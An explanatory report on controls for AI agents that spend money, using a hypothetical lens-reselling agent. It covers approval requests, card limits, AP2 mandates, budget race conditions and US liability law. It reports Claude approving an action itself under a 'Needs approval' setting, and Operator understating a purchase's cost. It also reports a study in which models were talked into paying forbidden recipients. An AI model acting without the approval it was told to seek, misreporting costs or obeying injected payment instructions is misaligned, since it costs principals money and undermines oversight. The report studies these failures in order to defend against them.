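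Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, using a language model to estimate the risk of many of them. With C at 25, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. Asking less often was safer because the reviewer was less tired when a dangerous action came up. With C at 50, the best share of actions to ask about rose to 72%.

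Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and that no human reviewers took part. In Yan's study, the group with the most requests blocked the most overreach, so 18 requests were apparently too few for fatigue to outweigh the benefit of asking. A lens agent that asked for approval on 20 listings a day would send 600 requests in a month. Fatigue is much more likely at that rate, though nobody has measured where it would begin.

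*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes planting known errors in an agent's work to test whether the person overseeing it notices them. The lens agent's software could occasionally include a fake listing whose photograph shows fungus in the lens. If the principal approved it, the software would buy nothing and record the miss. After several misses, it could send fewer approval requests and skip more of the doubtful lenses.

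### Permission settings in existing agents

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that commercial agents offer few options between constant permission requests and automated review that users can hardly see or control. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026.

Some of the settings were misleading. Under Claude's "Needs approval" setting, Claude sometimes approved an action itself. It once created an email draft without asking, and when the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The researchers found no permission settings for the remote browser used by ChatGPT's agent mode. The agent could open Gmail there freely, although ChatGPT needed permission to do so elsewhere. Michael and Roesner don't report any test purchases, and the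 companies may have changed these products since. Even so, a setting that appears to require approval may not make an agent ask before every payment.

Permission can also be hard to withdraw. Once Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had access to a folder, the researchers found no way to revoke that access within the app. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later. The lens agent's principal may want to stop it on day 12, after two bad purchases. A limit in the payment system would work even if the agent's own settings didn't.

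A good test of such settings would penalise unnecessary refusals as well as unauthorised payments. *Delegated AI Payment Safety Benchmark*, a funding proposal by Plunkett, proposes a benchmark called PayBench that would pair each trap, which the agent should refuse, with a similar-looking case that it should pay. Plunkett points out that an agent that refused everything would pass every trap but fail every lookalike. PayBench would start with 50 scenarios and grow towards 250, using a simulated merchant and payment system. It is still a plan, so it offers no evidence yet about how well agents follow payment rules. Plunkett works on payment infrastructure at Crossmint, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

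### Fewer questions for the lens agent

A reseller doesn't care whether a lens suits anyone's taste, which removes one source of disagreement in these studies. The principal might refuse a lens because it costs too much for its likely resale price, the listing leaves out something important, or the seller looks unreliable. Ordinary software can check much of this, so the rules can be more specific than "ask before spending money".

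The agent might buy without asking if the price is below its calculated maximum, the lens is returnable, the photographs show the glass, and several copies of the same model have sold recently. It might skip any lens whose seller wants payment outside the marketplace or won't answer a question about fungus. The principal would decide on the rest, such as a final-sale lens with a large expected profit from a seller with no ratings. These rules are an illustration, and the principal would have to check them against the results. But they settle most decisions in advance, which the rules in Yan's study usually did not.

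A question is also worth more when it could prevent a repeated mistake. If the agent has confused an old lens with its more expensive successor, it may make the same mistake on every copy it finds. Six such purchases, each resold at a loss of $39.80, would cost about $239. A $2 question before the first one is worthwhile if the chance of such a mistake is above 0.8%, provided the principal knows enough about lenses to spot it. The agent should therefore ask more readily about a model it hasn't bought before than about another copy of one it has already sold at a profit.

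The agent could also ask about several lenses in one message each evening. If five lenses share a $2 interruption, each question costs 40 cents, which is less than the expected profit of $2.83. But some of the lenses would sell to other people before the principal replied. For returnable lenses, the agent could avoid that by buying first and letting the principal reverse the purchase. Yan suggests something similar for reversible actions, with either a short countdown during which the user can cancel or an option to undo the action afterwards. Yan also suggests that software could look for patterns in a person's approvals and propose a narrower rule. For example, after approving five returnable lenses from well-rated sellers, the principal might agree to stop checking similar ones.

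Teaching the agent the principal's limits in advance would be harder to justify for a single month of trading. The method Shimizu and colleagues tested needed 30 to 40 answers. At a minute each, 40 answers about sample listings would cost $10 of the principal's time, while six lenses with an expected profit of $2.83 each would earn about $17. Teaching would make more sense for an agent that traded all year.

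If the agent buys without asking, the principal needs an accurate report soon enough to cancel or return the purchase. The reported amount should come from the card company or the marketplace, because Operator's own summary understated the cost of Fowler's eggs by $11.75.

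## Spending limits enforced by the payment system

A principal can write "never spend more than $500" in the agent's instructions, or give the agent a card with a $500 limit that the bank enforces. Most models obey a stated price limit, but an agent can lose count, or a seller's message can persuade it that the limit no longer applies. In either case, the bank still declines the payment. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) observes that instructions and agreements are text, and that text alone cannot make an agent comply.

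The card's limit works only if the agent has no other way to pay and can't change the limit. An agent could get around it by using a second card saved in the same browser, or raise it if it had access to the banking app where the principal set it.

### The same attacks with and without a check

Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, measured how much protection an enforced limit adds when people attack the agent. Between March and August 2026, members of the public tried to talk an AI agent in a simulated bank into sending money to forbidden recipients, with $6,500 in prizes on offer. Uchibeke then replayed 4,371 of their attempts against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In one version the bank carried out every transfer the model requested, while in the other an ordinary program first checked each request against the rules.

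Three levels of the game allowed payments to some recipients and not others. At those levels, the models sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 trials without the program. With the program, this never happened in 69,297 trials, and 25,370 payments still went through.

Even a failure rate of about 0.2% is a risk, because a fraudster can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Two of the 790 attack sessions at these levels accounted for half of the failures, so the average is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do. Because attempts from the same session resemble each other, Uchibeke treats the result of zero cautiously and gives an upper bound of 0.38% per session.

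The study measured only where the money went. At the strictest of the three levels, the models on their own requested a payment in 79.4% of trials, nearly always to the approved recipient, but Uchibeke doesn't judge whether those payments were justified. Uchibeke's company makes the checking software, although the data and scoring code are public.

### What card controls leave open

A single-use card is a card number that the issuer accepts for one payment, up to a set amount. If the lens agent received a new card with an $83 limit for each purchase, a dishonest seller who kept the number couldn't charge it again. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated payment service with a similar safeguard, where each payment produces a token that expires and works only once. The service rejected all 20 attempts to reuse a token. With limits of $10 per request and $100 per day,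 total spending in the tests fell from $550 to $400, but the size of that drop mainly reflects the limits and requests the researchers chose.

A list of approved merchants restricts whom the agent can pay. On many marketplaces, though, the card issuer sees only the marketplace as the merchant, so approving the marketplace lets the agent buy from any seller there.

A cap on each purchase doesn't limit the number of purchases, and a cap per period starts again when the period ends. With a cap of $100 a day, the lens agent could spend $3,000 in 30 days, six times its budget. Caps for each payee have a similar gap. The payment company Dakota warns in its documentation that without an overall ceiling, each new payee adds a new budget, so it requires a ceiling on the total amount or number of the agent's payments before a customer can add a payee.

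An agent's permission to buy can expire long before the job ends. By the earlier arithmetic, the lens agent has to finish buying within about four days to sell everything by day 30. The principal could have that permission expire on day 4 and let the agent keep selling for the rest of the month.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) combines many of these controls. A program checks each payment against a purchase limit, a budget, a minimum balance, and the permitted hours, recipients, payment networks and payment methods. It also checks whether the agent has paid the recipient before. A payment that fails any check goes to the principal for review, and raising a spending limit requires a fingerprint or similar confirmation. Wang designed the system for cryptocurrency, and its protection fails if the agent can reach the signing software without going through these checks.

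Wang sets a target of automatically blocking at least 90% of unauthorised payments while blocking or questioning at most 5% of legitimate ones. This is an untested hypothesis, though Wang includes a plan for testing it. The 5% target would be hard to meet in the lens trade because the agent rarely buys from the same person twice. If each seller counts as a new recipient, almost every purchase would go to the principal for approval.

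### How AP2 records what the user allowed

These controls restrict how much the agent pays and to whom, but mostly don't restrict what it buys. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds information about the purchase through two signed mandates. The checkout mandate covers the order and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the payment method, and goes to the firms that handle the money.

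A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check who signed a record and whether it has changed since. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and AP2's *Flow Examples*, a purchase with the user present works as follows:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the finished order.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software instead of a language model.
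3. The user reads and approves them there, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both. Each mandate contains a hash of the order, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the order.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the firm that supplies the user's payment details. The provider checks the mandate and returns a payment token.
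5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant confirms that the order is the one it signed and starts the payment, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to that order.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

An absent user approves two "open" mandates in advance, because there is no finished order to approve yet. These mandates contain conditions and the agent's public key. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs two "closed" mandates for that order with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The merchant checks the order against the user's conditions, and the credential provider checks the payment. These checks must run in ordinary software, even at firms that use language models elsewhere.

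In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user lets an agent buy one particular gold trainer from one shop within an hour. The accompanying payment mandate sets a limit of $200, and the agent signs for a purchase of $199.

This works because the user knows exactly which product to name. AP2 restricts items with a list of product IDs, and the lens agent's principal can't list the IDs of used lenses that aren't on sale yet. An open checkout mandate with such a list also covers only one order. Developers can define new conditions, such as "any used 50 mm lens", but every merchant would need software that can check them. A merchant can also send an order back for the user's approval, for example when the user didn't ask for a specific product, so the lens agent might again have to ask about every purchase.

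The trusted surface may sign with a key belonging to the company that supplies the agent rather than one belonging to the user. The record is then reliable only if that company reported the user's approval honestly.

Small errors in the documents could also lead firms to enforce the wrong limit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limit for a purchase in cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A firm that read a limit of 20,000 cents as dollars would allow $20,000 instead of $200.

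Signing a limit doesn't guarantee that anyone enforces it. To enforce a total budget, some firm has to add up every purchase made under the same mandate. In mid-2026, FARIGATE, a gateway that checks agents' actions, recorded AP2's budget but did not yet enforce it. Its documentation listed adding up the purchases as future work. According to the documentation of UCP, Google's shopping protocol, the mandates also apply only where both the shop and the agent's platform support them.

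### Visa and Mastercard

Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as a way for a merchant's computers to confirm that a request comes from a genuine agent, while AP2 records what the user authorised. An agent could pass Visa's check and still buy the wrong lens. Visa's planned controls for ChatGPT, with their spending caps and merchant restrictions, are closer to AP2's payment mandate.

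Mastercard, American Express, PayPal and others supported AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Mastercard has also developed a scheme with Google, Verifiable Intent, which like AP2 concerns the user's authorisation. The Universal Commerce Protocol Blog reports that both are now part of the work of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys. The blog and *Protocol Deep Dive* are unofficial, so they support only a rough comparison, and they don't establish which limits the card networks would enforce themselves.

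### Two purchases at once

A budget check can fail even when every part of the system works as designed. Suppose the lens agent has spent $300 of its $500 and finds two lenses at $150 each. It requests both payments at almost the same moment. The software checks the first against the remaining $200 and approves it. Before recording that payment, it checks the second against the same $200 and approves it too, bringing the agent's total spending to $600.

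The solution is to reserve the money in the same step as the check. The software approves a payment only if

spent + reserved + new payment ≤ $500

and it adds the new payment to the reserved amount before it looks at any other request. The first lens passes, because $300 + $0 + $150 is $450. The second fails, because $300 + $150 + $150 is $600. When the first payment completes, its $150 moves from reserved to spent. If the payment definitely fails, the software releases the money. If no answer arrives, it has to keep the reservation, because the payment may still go through.

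AP2's budget rule is to check the total, then add the new amount after approval, so software that left a gap between the two steps could make the $600 mistake. AP2 also forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate until a receipt shows that the previous attempt failed, but a hijacked agent might ignore that rule. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that AP2's guidance therefore describes ordinary software guarding the agent's signing key. According to Dakota, its system does something similar to reservation by counting a scheduled payment against the budget for the period in which it falls due, even before the payment is made.

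Reservations should also cover offers. If the lens agent has $100 left and offers $80 for each of three lenses, all three sellers may accept. The payment system will stop the second and third payments, but two sellers will already have accepted offers that the agent can't pay for. To prevent that, the software would have to reserve $80 before the agent sends each offer.

### Gross spending and net exposure

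A reseller spends the same money repeatedly. If the lens agent buys and resells $500 of stock ten times, reinvesting the same $500 each time, its gross spending is $5,000. A $500 cap on gross spending would stop it after the first round. AP2's budget is a cap of this kind, because it adds each approved payment to a running total and doesn't subtract refunds. Even a shopper who returned a $200 pair of shoes and bought another pair at the same price would need a $400 budget.

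Net exposure is the money tied up or lost at a given moment. For the lens agent, it consists of payments in progress, the cost of unsold lenses and any losses so far. The table uses the prices, fees and postage from the earlier lens example.

| Event | Total purchases | Net exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys six lenses at $80 | $480 | $480 |
| It sells one for $130 | $480 | $400 |
| It buys a seventh lens for $80 | $560 | $480 |
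| The first buyer returns the lens | $560 | $584 |

A $500 gross cap blocks the seventh lens. A $500 net cap allows it, but the return of the first lens then pushes the exposure over the limit, because the agent has that lens back and has paid $24 in postage. The software could avoid this by waiting until the return period ends before treating a sale as final, but that would slow the business down. It should also count a refund from a seller only when the money arrives.

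Unsold lenses need an equally cautious rule, which is to value them at cost. The six lenses then tie up $480 of the budget until someone buys them. If the software used their $130 asking prices instead, the agent would seem to own $780 of stock and to have risked nothing. A clearance sale frees only the amount it brings in. If the agent sells an $80 lens for $40.20, its exposure falls to $439.80, and it can't afford another lens at $80.

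A net cap allows more profit, but it also lets a bad strategy run for longer. With an average profit of $2.83 per lens, one round of six lenses earns about $17 and ten rounds about $170. If the agent overestimates prices and loses $5.09 per lens, a gross cap stops it after one round, with a loss of about $31. Under a net cap, it could lose about $220 over ten rounds, even though its losses would force it to buy fewer lenses as it went on. The principal could combine a $500 net cap with a pause to review the accounts after every $1,000 of purchases.

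The firm that enforces a net cap has to know about sales as well as purchases. A card issuer sees payments and refunds on the card, but usually not what a lens sold for on another marketplace. The agent shouldn't supply that figure itself because it may get it wrong, as Operator did when it misreported the cost of a box of eggs. A simpler arrangement is a separate prepaid account that starts with $500 and receives the proceeds of each sale, so that its balance acts as the limit. The agent can then turn over $5,000 without risking more than the original $500 and any retained profit, as long as refunds to buyers also come out of that account.

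### Limiting the number of payments

A money cap can be a poor substitute for a limit on the number of payments. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a payer approves four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units, and an alternative recipient for each. At most one payment may go to its alternative. The payer then decides to redirect the largest payment, but the payments are due before the software can verify that decision.

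A cap on redirected money would have to be at least 12 units to allow the payer's intended change. A hijacked agent could then send the 12 units to the old recipient and redirect all three payments of 4 units, so that all 24 units went to the wrong people. If the software allows only one redirected payment, the agent can misdirect at most 16 units, by sending the 12 to the old recipient and redirecting one payment of 4. Zheng and colleagues prove that no rule can lower this maximum unless it blocks a plan the payer approved or uses information, received in time, about which plan is correct.

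To test how much this might matter when amounts vary more, they used 356,613 transactions from an IBM simulation. In batches of 16 to 64 payments, a quarter of which could go to an alternative recipient, limiting the number of such payments reduced the worst-case loss by 16% to 17% compared with the tightest money cap. The reduction was only 2.7% in a separate set of test scenarios that kept their original payments. These figures concern the most a hijacked agent could misdirect, not how often agents are hijacked.

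The lens agent's payments don't have alternative recipients, but the principal could still combine a $500 cap with a limit of six purchases. That would prevent the agent from mistakenly buying 50 plastic lens covers at $10 each. AP2 already includes a condition that limits the number of payments.

### Stopping an agent after it has sent a payment

Revoking an agent's permission to pay may come too late to stop a payment already in progress. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel firm whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment. No reply arrives, so the firm pauses the agent. The payment might still go through minutes later, or it might already have gone through without the confirmation reaching the firm. The firm needs to find out what it has already paid and whether any more money can leave.

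Nandi and colleagues propose that the payment service record each payment before authorising it. When someone stops the agent, the service accepts no new payments and waits until each recorded one has either completed or become impossible. They proved, using the proof-checking program Lean, that no further payment can then occur. If the payment provider also reports every outcome truthfully, the service can determine exactly which payments took place.

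The researchers tested their software on 864 sequences of events, such as a lost reply or a cancellation during payment. It resolved 768 and correctly left the other 96 open because a payment could still happen. Another 84 tests ran several processes at once and initially exposed a bug. One process read that a payment was pending, another recorded its final outcome, and the first then submitted its outdated answer. The software treated this as a contradiction and could never close the accounts. The researchers fixed the bug by making each reading and the resulting update a single step, much as a reservation does for a budget.

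All of these tests used a simulated payment provider, and the proof doesn't cover amounts or refunds. The proof also assumes that every payment goes through the service. If the lens agent has another card, the service's records can include every payment made through the service but miss what the agent spent on that card.

The same software reserves budgets, although the proof doesn't cover that part. If an agent claims $300 of a $500 travel budget and the firm then stops the agent, the $300 stays reserved because the agent may already have spent it. A principal who stops the lens agent on day 12 should likewise wait for any unfinished payments before giving the remaining money to another agent.

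### Wanted, genuine and resaleable

Suppose the agent pays $80 for a counterfeit lens. The price is below the limit, the marketplace is on the list, the mandate hasn't expired and every signature is valid. The merchant's signature confirms what the seller offered, but a counterfeiter can sign a listing as easily as an honest seller can, so someone has to examine the lens itself.

A mandate also can't show that the principal wanted the item, only that the purchase met the conditions the principal approved. The agent drafts those conditions, and if it has confused an old lens with its more expensive successor, the principal may approve the mistake. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that enforcement can't fix an agreement whose terms are wrong. Their system requires a mathematical proof that each action respects an agreed contract. When a contract depends on judgement, such as whether a hotel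 is good enough, the parties choose an AI model in advance and treat its rating as the truth. A contract for a lens could have a model judge photographs in the same way, but the agent would then buy a fake whenever the model mistook it for a real one.

When the agent pays, a merchant or bank can't verify that a lens will resell at a profit, because that is a forecast. They could check that the order can be returned, which would reduce the loss if the forecast is wrong. The order in AP2's trainer example includes a 30-day return policy, and a developer could define a condition that rejects any order without one. The principal would then have time to inspect the lens and send it back.

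## Who is liable, and who may shut the agent out

Suppose the principal has told the lens agent never to buy anything it can't return. The agent buys an $80 final-sale lens anyway, using the principal's marketplace account and saved card. The seller ships the lens as described, but the principal wants the money back.

US law treats the contract with the seller separately from the payment, and few precedents on either involve AI agents. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as finding "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what AI agents do. Lawyers therefore have to apply rules written for people and for much simpler programs.

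### Does the agent's click bind the principal?

A program can make a contract for its user. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act without a person reviewing what it does. Under section 14, such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made by programs, if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

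The principal is less obviously responsible for a click that broke their instructions. The official comments to UETA treat an electronic agent as its user's tool and count its actions as the user's own. On that view, the principal bought the lens, and private instructions to the agent make no difference to the seller.

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, would probably lead to the same result. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has permitted. It has apparent authority if the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe it has permission. Here the principal gave the agent a registered account and a working card, and the seller didn't know about the ban on final sales. If a human assistant had placed the order, the principal would have to honour it. The answer could be different if the seller had reason to suspect a mistake, or had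 caused it by planting an instruction in the listing.

The principal can't use UETA's error rule to cancel a purchase the agent made by mistake. The rule covers only errors that people make themselves when dealing with someone else's program, such as ordering 11 lenses instead of one, and only if the program gave them no chance to correct the error. That leaves the ordinary law of mistake, which rarely helps a buyer when the seller did nothing wrong.

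In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered whether a cryptocurrency exchange had the right to reverse trades between computer programs. A fault on the exchange had led the programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. Most of the judges held that the exchange had no right to reverse the trades, because the programmer on the winning side hadn't known that the other side would be trading by mistake. Those programs always produced the same output from the same input, so it made sense to ask what the programmer knew. A language model is much harder to predict, and a court might need a different test.

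### Was the payment authorised?

Regulation E is the main US rule for debit cards and bank transfers from consumer accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if another person initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit, unless the consumer gave that person the card or login. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the permission given. The consumer is fully liable for that person's transfers until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make them.

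The principal would bear the loss whether a court treated the lens agent like the co-worker or as a tool, since a payment made with a tool would be the principal's own. The principal also has a lens, which looks like a benefit.

Regulation E gives more protection against theft. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50, but the limit rises with delay. Prompt injection falls between theft and overreach, because the fraudster never obtains the card but gets the agent to use it. The principal could argue that the fraudster initiated the payment through the agent. The bank could reply that the principal's own software sent it, much as if the principal had fallen for a scam. Which argument would prevail seems to be an open question.

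Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but a purchase isn't unauthorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. The apparent authority that helps the seller enforce the contract would therefore also defeat the principal's claim against the card issuer.

Consumers can also try to recover money by disputing a credit card charge for goods that never arrived or weren't what the seller had agreed to deliver, normally within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. This would help if the agent paid for a 50 mm lens and received a different one, but not if the seller delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

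Businesses that pay by wire have less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a code or a digital signature. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the bank can usually treat an order as the customer's even if nobody authorised it. The customer can avoid liability by proving that the order didn't come from anyone entrusted with its payments, or from anyone who gained access through a source it controlled. A business would struggle to prove this if a stranger hijacked an agent holding its valid credentials.

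So the principal will probably have to pay for the final-sale lens, unless the marketplace or the seller agrees to a refund. If the card had been stolen, the card issuer would bear the loss first, though card network rules often let it pass the loss to the merchant. The company that supplied the agent is the hardest party to recover from, because consumer software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability and US product-liability law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses. A signed mandate could help prove that the agent exceeded its instructions, but a lawsuit over $80 would rarely be worth the effort.

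### Could agency law govern software?

There is a good argument for applying agency law to AI agents. Courts have long experience with people who act for others and use their own judgement. Its rules place losses on the person who chose the agent, gave it instructions and hoped to profit from its work. They also protect sellers, who can't see those instructions, and don't require courts to decide whether a program has intentions.

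However, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US agency law, requires an agent to be a person and treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. A human buyer who ignores instructions has to compensate the principal, and may also be liable to the seller if the principal isn't bound. But a program has no money to pay damages and owes nobody a duty of loyalty, so applying agency law to it would make the principal responsible for its mistakes without giving them anyone to sue.

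The missing duties matter most when the supplier's interests conflict with the user's. A human buying agent who secretly took a commission from a lens seller would normally have to hand it over to the principal. It is unclear whether a company must do the same if its software favours sellers that pay the company. Lawmakers could put such duties on the supplier, which can change the software and has assets. But the supplier of a general-purpose agent may know nothing about used lenses, and making it pay for every bad purchase would also reward users who give careless instructions.

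Courts are unlikely to accept that the software alone is responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The United Nations' 2024 model law on automated contracting doesn't use the concept of an agent. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out. It also limits the other side's right to rely on an action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known this. These rules would handle a planted instruction fairly well, but they bind nobody until a country adopts them.

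### Amazon v. Perplexity

A marketplace may refuse to deal with an agent even if the agent's principal accepts responsibility for everything it does. The main US case on this concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which has an optional assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains that the browser runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

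Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Comet entered customers' accounts and that its activity was indistinguishable from a person's. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's account that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it within 24 hours. Amazon also said it contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. Amazon (2025) demanded in a letter on 31 October that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser", and it sued in November.

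Perplexity called Amazon's lawsuit a "bald attempt" to keep out agents that don't see advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon made more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, as The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* notes, and that business depends on people looking at its pages.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to apply until the court decides the case. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's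 Comet browser*.

Her reasoning followed a 2016 appeals decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that no court had applied that decision to AI agents before. Power Ventures had entered Facebook accounts with their users' permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court compared this to a bank customer who lends a friend the key to a safe deposit box. If the friend arrives carrying a shotgun, the bank can still ban the friend from the building. By the same reasoning, Amazon's customers could give Comet their passwords but couldn't authorize it to access Amazon's computers against Amazon's wishes.

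The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems and required it to delete the customer data it had collected there. Chesney delayed the ban for a week to give Perplexity time to appeal, and Perplexity appealed the day after the order. Law360 reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit appeals court had paused the order. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) therefore write that the injunction "would have" barred the shopping tool.

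The judges still found the analogy to a key difficult at the June hearing. According to a report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving the key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, as Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains, so the court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, because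 Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution. It treated the California law the same way.

The Ninth Circuit found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a website's ban, and *Power Ventures* remains good law. A footnote in the opinion leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. The court wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as under tort law. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that this was the first federal appeals ruling on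 how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

The result may depend on where the browser runs. The lens agent could work on the principal's laptop, as Comet does, or on a server its supplier operates. If it ran on the server, the supplier's computer would contact the marketplace directly, and the Ninth Circuit's main factual reason for excusing Perplexity would no longer apply.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling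 the appeals court something that was contradicted by information from Perplexity's own servers.

Perplexity asked the trial judge to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That would fit the August ruling, since employees are people and their employer can be responsible for what they do. Eslinger reported on 1 December that the judge had cut parts of the lawsuit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). To survive at this stage, a claim only has to be legally sufficient if its allegations are true, so no court has yet decided whether Perplexity did anything unlawful.

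### What marketplace terms allow

Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse without a court order. On 20 September, shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon began to see a message that an unauthorised agent violated the terms they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had already asked Meta to remove the site from Muse. Amazon also said Muse appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that the agent can use stored passwords and payment details without seeing them.

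Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that all of Amazon's complaints concern Meta, while the terms bind the shopper. A website's robots.txt file lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. In September 2026, Amazon's file barred 99 named agents from the entire site. But Muse had no published name to list, and the file can't stop a program that ignores it.

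The lens agent's principal is probably more likely to have their account suspended than to be sued, because the marketplace can suspend an account without proving a loss. Muse also runs on a remote computer with its own browser, so it is doubtful whether Meta could rely on the ruling that helped Perplexity.

eBay's terms are even more relevant to a reseller. Since February 2026, its user agreement has banned "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and other automated systems that place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. An agent that bought lenses there on its own would break this rule. Approving each order might not be enough, because the agreement restricts automated access in general and names these systems only as examples. For selling, eBay does offer approved software an official connection for managing listings.

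The Paypers reported that Shopify, by contrast, would let Muse complete purchases through its software. Amazon's own Buy for Me agent identifies itself to other brands' websites and lets them opt out, and Amazon argues that Meta should give it the same choice. The argument is reasonable, but Amazon also benefits from keeping rival shopping assistants away from its customers. No US appeals court has decided how far a marketplace can use its terms to stop customers from choosing their own agents.

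### When the principal buys to resell

Regulation E covers accounts set up mainly for personal, family or household purposes. A principal who opens a separate bank account for the lens business would lose that protection, although a separate account is otherwise a good way to cap losses. Credit cards offer more protection. The $50 limit on unauthorised use applies to business cards too, with an exception for some larger employers. The right to dispute charges for undelivered goods generally doesn't apply to business cards, but it does apply to a personal card that the owner occasionally uses for business, though that use would be harder to describe as occasional if the agent bought stock every week.

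A reseller also takes on duties that most private sellers don't have. Under Article 2 of the UCC, someone who regularly deals in lenses implicitly promises that the lenses are fit for ordinary use, unless the listing excludes this. Any seller who states a fact about the goods can be held to it, even if they copied it innocently from the original listing, and may be unable to recover the money from the original seller.

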